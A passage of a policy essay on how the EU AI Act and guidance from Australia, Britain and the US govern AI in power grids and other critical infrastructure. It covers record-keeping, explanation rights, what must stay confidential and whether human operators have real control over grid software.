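Keeping records for six months may not be enough. ERCOT, the Texas grid company, found that some errors in electricity prices could go unnoticed for longer than that, so the relevant records might be gone before anyone investigates. The Act also requires certain biometric systems to record who verified a result, but has no such specific rule for infrastructure. A log could therefore comply with Article 12 without showing which operator approved a switching plan or whether she opened the alternatives first.

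As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to regulators within two days of becoming aware of it. "Irreversible" is an odd condition for a power grid, because companies restored supply within days even after the 2003 blackout. If a disruption that ends counts as reversible, the two-day rule would cover very few blackouts. Other grounds for reporting, such as deaths or serious property damage, could still apply, but they allow more time.

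Australia's binding rules come from its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which is not specific to AI. CISC's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from the Australian centre that oversees infrastructure security, explains how the rules apply to AI. Companies must maintain a programme for managing risks, including those from cyberattacks and suppliers, and report cyber security incidents with a relevant or significant impact, including those that involve AI.

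CISC also advises companies not to rely on AI output for critical systems and to have a person oversee any decision based on it, but companies can largely decide for themselves how to manage risks. They must report cyber security incidents, but this duty does not clearly cover a program that sends power over the wrong line because of a poor forecast, even though the error may cause as much damage as an attack.

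Other regulators have mostly added guidance to existing duties. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance in 2025 on how energy companies should govern AI, manage its risks and make sure staff are competent to use it. In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper that considers both how much autonomy an AI has and what happens if it fails. This distinction is also useful for grids, where a program that suggests when to repair a transformer needs a different level of scrutiny from one that switches lines by itself, even if both count as high-risk in the EU.

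CISA and its partners advise companies to set thresholds for switching from AI back to conventional systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety standards. If a company reported its thresholds and how often the AI crossed them, a regulator could track the AI's reliability without having to understand the model.

But the guidance doesn't suggest any threshold values. It includes an invented example of a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only requirement for false alarms, which might distract staff, is that they be rare, actionable and accompanied by context. A company could meet its savings target and still have no agreed point at which to switch the tool off. Grid companies would also have to choose most of their own thresholds because, according to the guidance, current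 AI standards are mainly suited to office computing.

### What the public can find out

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that companies or authorities make about them using high-risk AI systems, but it excludes critical infrastructure. Where the right applies, people can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments left the article unchanged.

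Suppose a power grid is close to collapse and software chooses which districts to disconnect. A woman who depends on a breathing machine at home loses power for six hours. Article 86 would let her ask for an explanation if an AI system had helped refuse her a public benefit, but it doesn't let her ask why the software chose her district, even though the power cut could have killed her.

Reasonable arguments support this exclusion. A blackout can affect a million people at once, and answering each of them separately would occupy the engineers needed to restore the supply. Most of the answers would also be identical. Explaining why one district was safer to disconnect than another might reveal which lines the grid depends on most.

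These are better arguments for a single public account than for no explanation. People in the disconnected districts could reasonably ask whether the software protected hospitals, whether the same districts lose power every time, and who approved the rules. A company could answer all these questions without publishing a map of its weak points.

The Act exempts infrastructure from other forms of public scrutiny as well. Some organisations must assess how certain high-risk systems will affect people's fundamental rights before using them, but this duty does not cover critical infrastructure. Under the 2024 text, member states register infrastructure systems nationally instead of in the EU's partly public database. Article 26 requires companies to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, with no exception for infrastructure. But it is doubtful whether disconnecting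 a whole district counts as a decision about its residents.

Under the European Union's amended rules, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the authority that supervises the AI system. That authority must request the documents from the provider or the infrastructure company if necessary. If residents suspected that the software always disconnected poorer districts first, an equality body might be able to investigate. But the case would have to fall within the body's legal mandate, and someone would have to notice the pattern without having seen the data.

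The public has so far learned most about automation failures from official investigations, such as those into the 2003 blackout and the British air traffic failure, not from a right to explanations. A law requiring an independent, published investigation of every large outage would probably reveal more to the public than Article 86 could, and it would also cover software that is not AI.

### What has to stay secret

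Attackers can use some information about infrastructure, such as network diagrams, for years. CISA and its partners warn that even short-lived data can become a lasting risk. A single voltage measurement is soon of little use, but a model trained on many of them may retain patterns that reveal how the system behaves, so companies have to protect the model as well as the data.

The guidance recommends designs that send data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the control network. This limits what an attacker who breaks into the AI system could do. The vendor can still learn about the grid from the data, so the company also needs a contract that covers how the vendor stores the data and uses it for training.

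Vendors also have secrets, such as source code and training methods, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information. Companies under investigation by the EU's AI Office have a right to see their case file, subject to the protection of other people's business secrets. The office must publish its final decisions, including the names of the parties and any penalties, while protecting confidential information.

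Security and trade secrecy are different reasons for withholding information, but companies can present one as the other. An attacker gains very little from knowing that a tool gave bad advice 12 times last year, while a competitor could use the figure in its advertising. A vendor that cites security when it refuses to publish this error rate is therefore protecting its sales. A precise list of the conditions in which the tool fails, however, could help an attacker.

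It helps to consider who needs each piece of information and what someone else could do with it.

| Information | Who should normally see it | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Which line would overload after a particular fault | Operators, the company's engineers, the regulator | An attacker could choose that line |
| The model's source code and training data | The provider, and the regulator when it needs them | Competitors could copy it, and attackers could look for flaws |
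| How often the system gave bad advice or went back to its fallback | The public | The company or vendor looks bad |
| Who had to approve an action, and whether they did | The regulator, and the public after a major failure | A junior employee could become a scapegoat |

Delaying publication can also reduce the conflict. The task force on the 2003 blackout reported which lines failed, how heavily loaded they were and when each one disconnected. Publishing these details on the afternoon of the blackout could have helped an attacker. By the time the final report came out the following year, readers could learn from them at much less risk. A company could give its regulator a full report within days and publish most of it after correcting the weakness.

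When a regulator keeps information confidential, nobody else can check its conclusions. If a law replaces public disclosure with this kind of supervision, the regulator needs engineers who can read the logs, rerun the tests and challenge the company's explanation. It also has to use its powers. The British aviation regulator could have audited the flight plan software but chose not to.

### When the human overseer has no real control

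A company can meet a requirement for human oversight by putting someone in front of a screen, but people are poor at catching rare errors in reliable software. Laws that require oversight can then give false reassurance, because the operator appears to be in control while the software in effect decides. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the operator who pressed "confirm".

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough for critical infrastructure. They distinguish four arrangements and match them to different tasks:

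- The software acts alone within fixed limits, for example to balance loads within milliseconds.
- It acts alone while a person watches and can take over, for example in steady operation.
- A person has to approve each action, for example when reconfiguring a network or restoring service.
- People set the goals, limits and rules in advance, and decide on difficult trade-offs during a crisis.

Sharma and Pursiainen expect companies to combine different levels of human control and switch between them. On a grid, protective relays would act alone, the balancing software would run under supervision, and an operator would approve changes to the grid's topology. This is more useful than a general demand for "human oversight" because it specifies what the person has to do in each case. But their paper includes no experiment testing whether operators would cope well with moving between these levels.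 Someone who has only been watching for six hours may suddenly have to approve several actions in ten minutes, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of alerts can overload operators.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification, emphasises whether people can observe an AI system and take control of it in time. A regulator could test this by timing operators in a simulator. If the software hands over a problem ten minutes before a line disconnects, but operators usually need twelve minutes to understand the situation and act, they don't have effective control, whatever authority their job description gives them.

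The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, and it requires designers to consider automation bias, but it does not set a minimum share of bad recommendations that overseers must catch. This is partly sensible, because no single figure would suit both a traffic light and a power grid. But without any measurement, a company could meet the oversight duty mostly with certificates and training records.

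Regulators could ask companies for better evidence, such as results from simulator tests in which some of the software's recommendations are deliberately wrong. They could also ask for logs, if these record when each proposal appeared and when someone approved it. Suppose operators need about 90 seconds to read a new switching plan, but the log shows that half of all approvals took less than six seconds. Most of the operators who approved that quickly can't have read the plan, but they might have known it already, as TenneT's operators know their fixed shortlist. A regulator would have to ask about this before drawing conclusions.

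The operator's authority is also easy to overstate. If she rejects a good recommendation, the next report lists the extra cost under her name, but if she accepts a bad one, she can say that she followed the software. A company that wants her to reject bad advice must accept that she will sometimes reject good advice too, and not punish her for it. The right to override a program is also worth little if she has to supervise five of them at once.

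When nobody can review a decision properly in the time available, companies and regulators should treat it as automatic, like a protective relay's, even if someone formally approves it. The people who chose the software's limits, rather than the operator who had six seconds to object, would then be responsible for the result.
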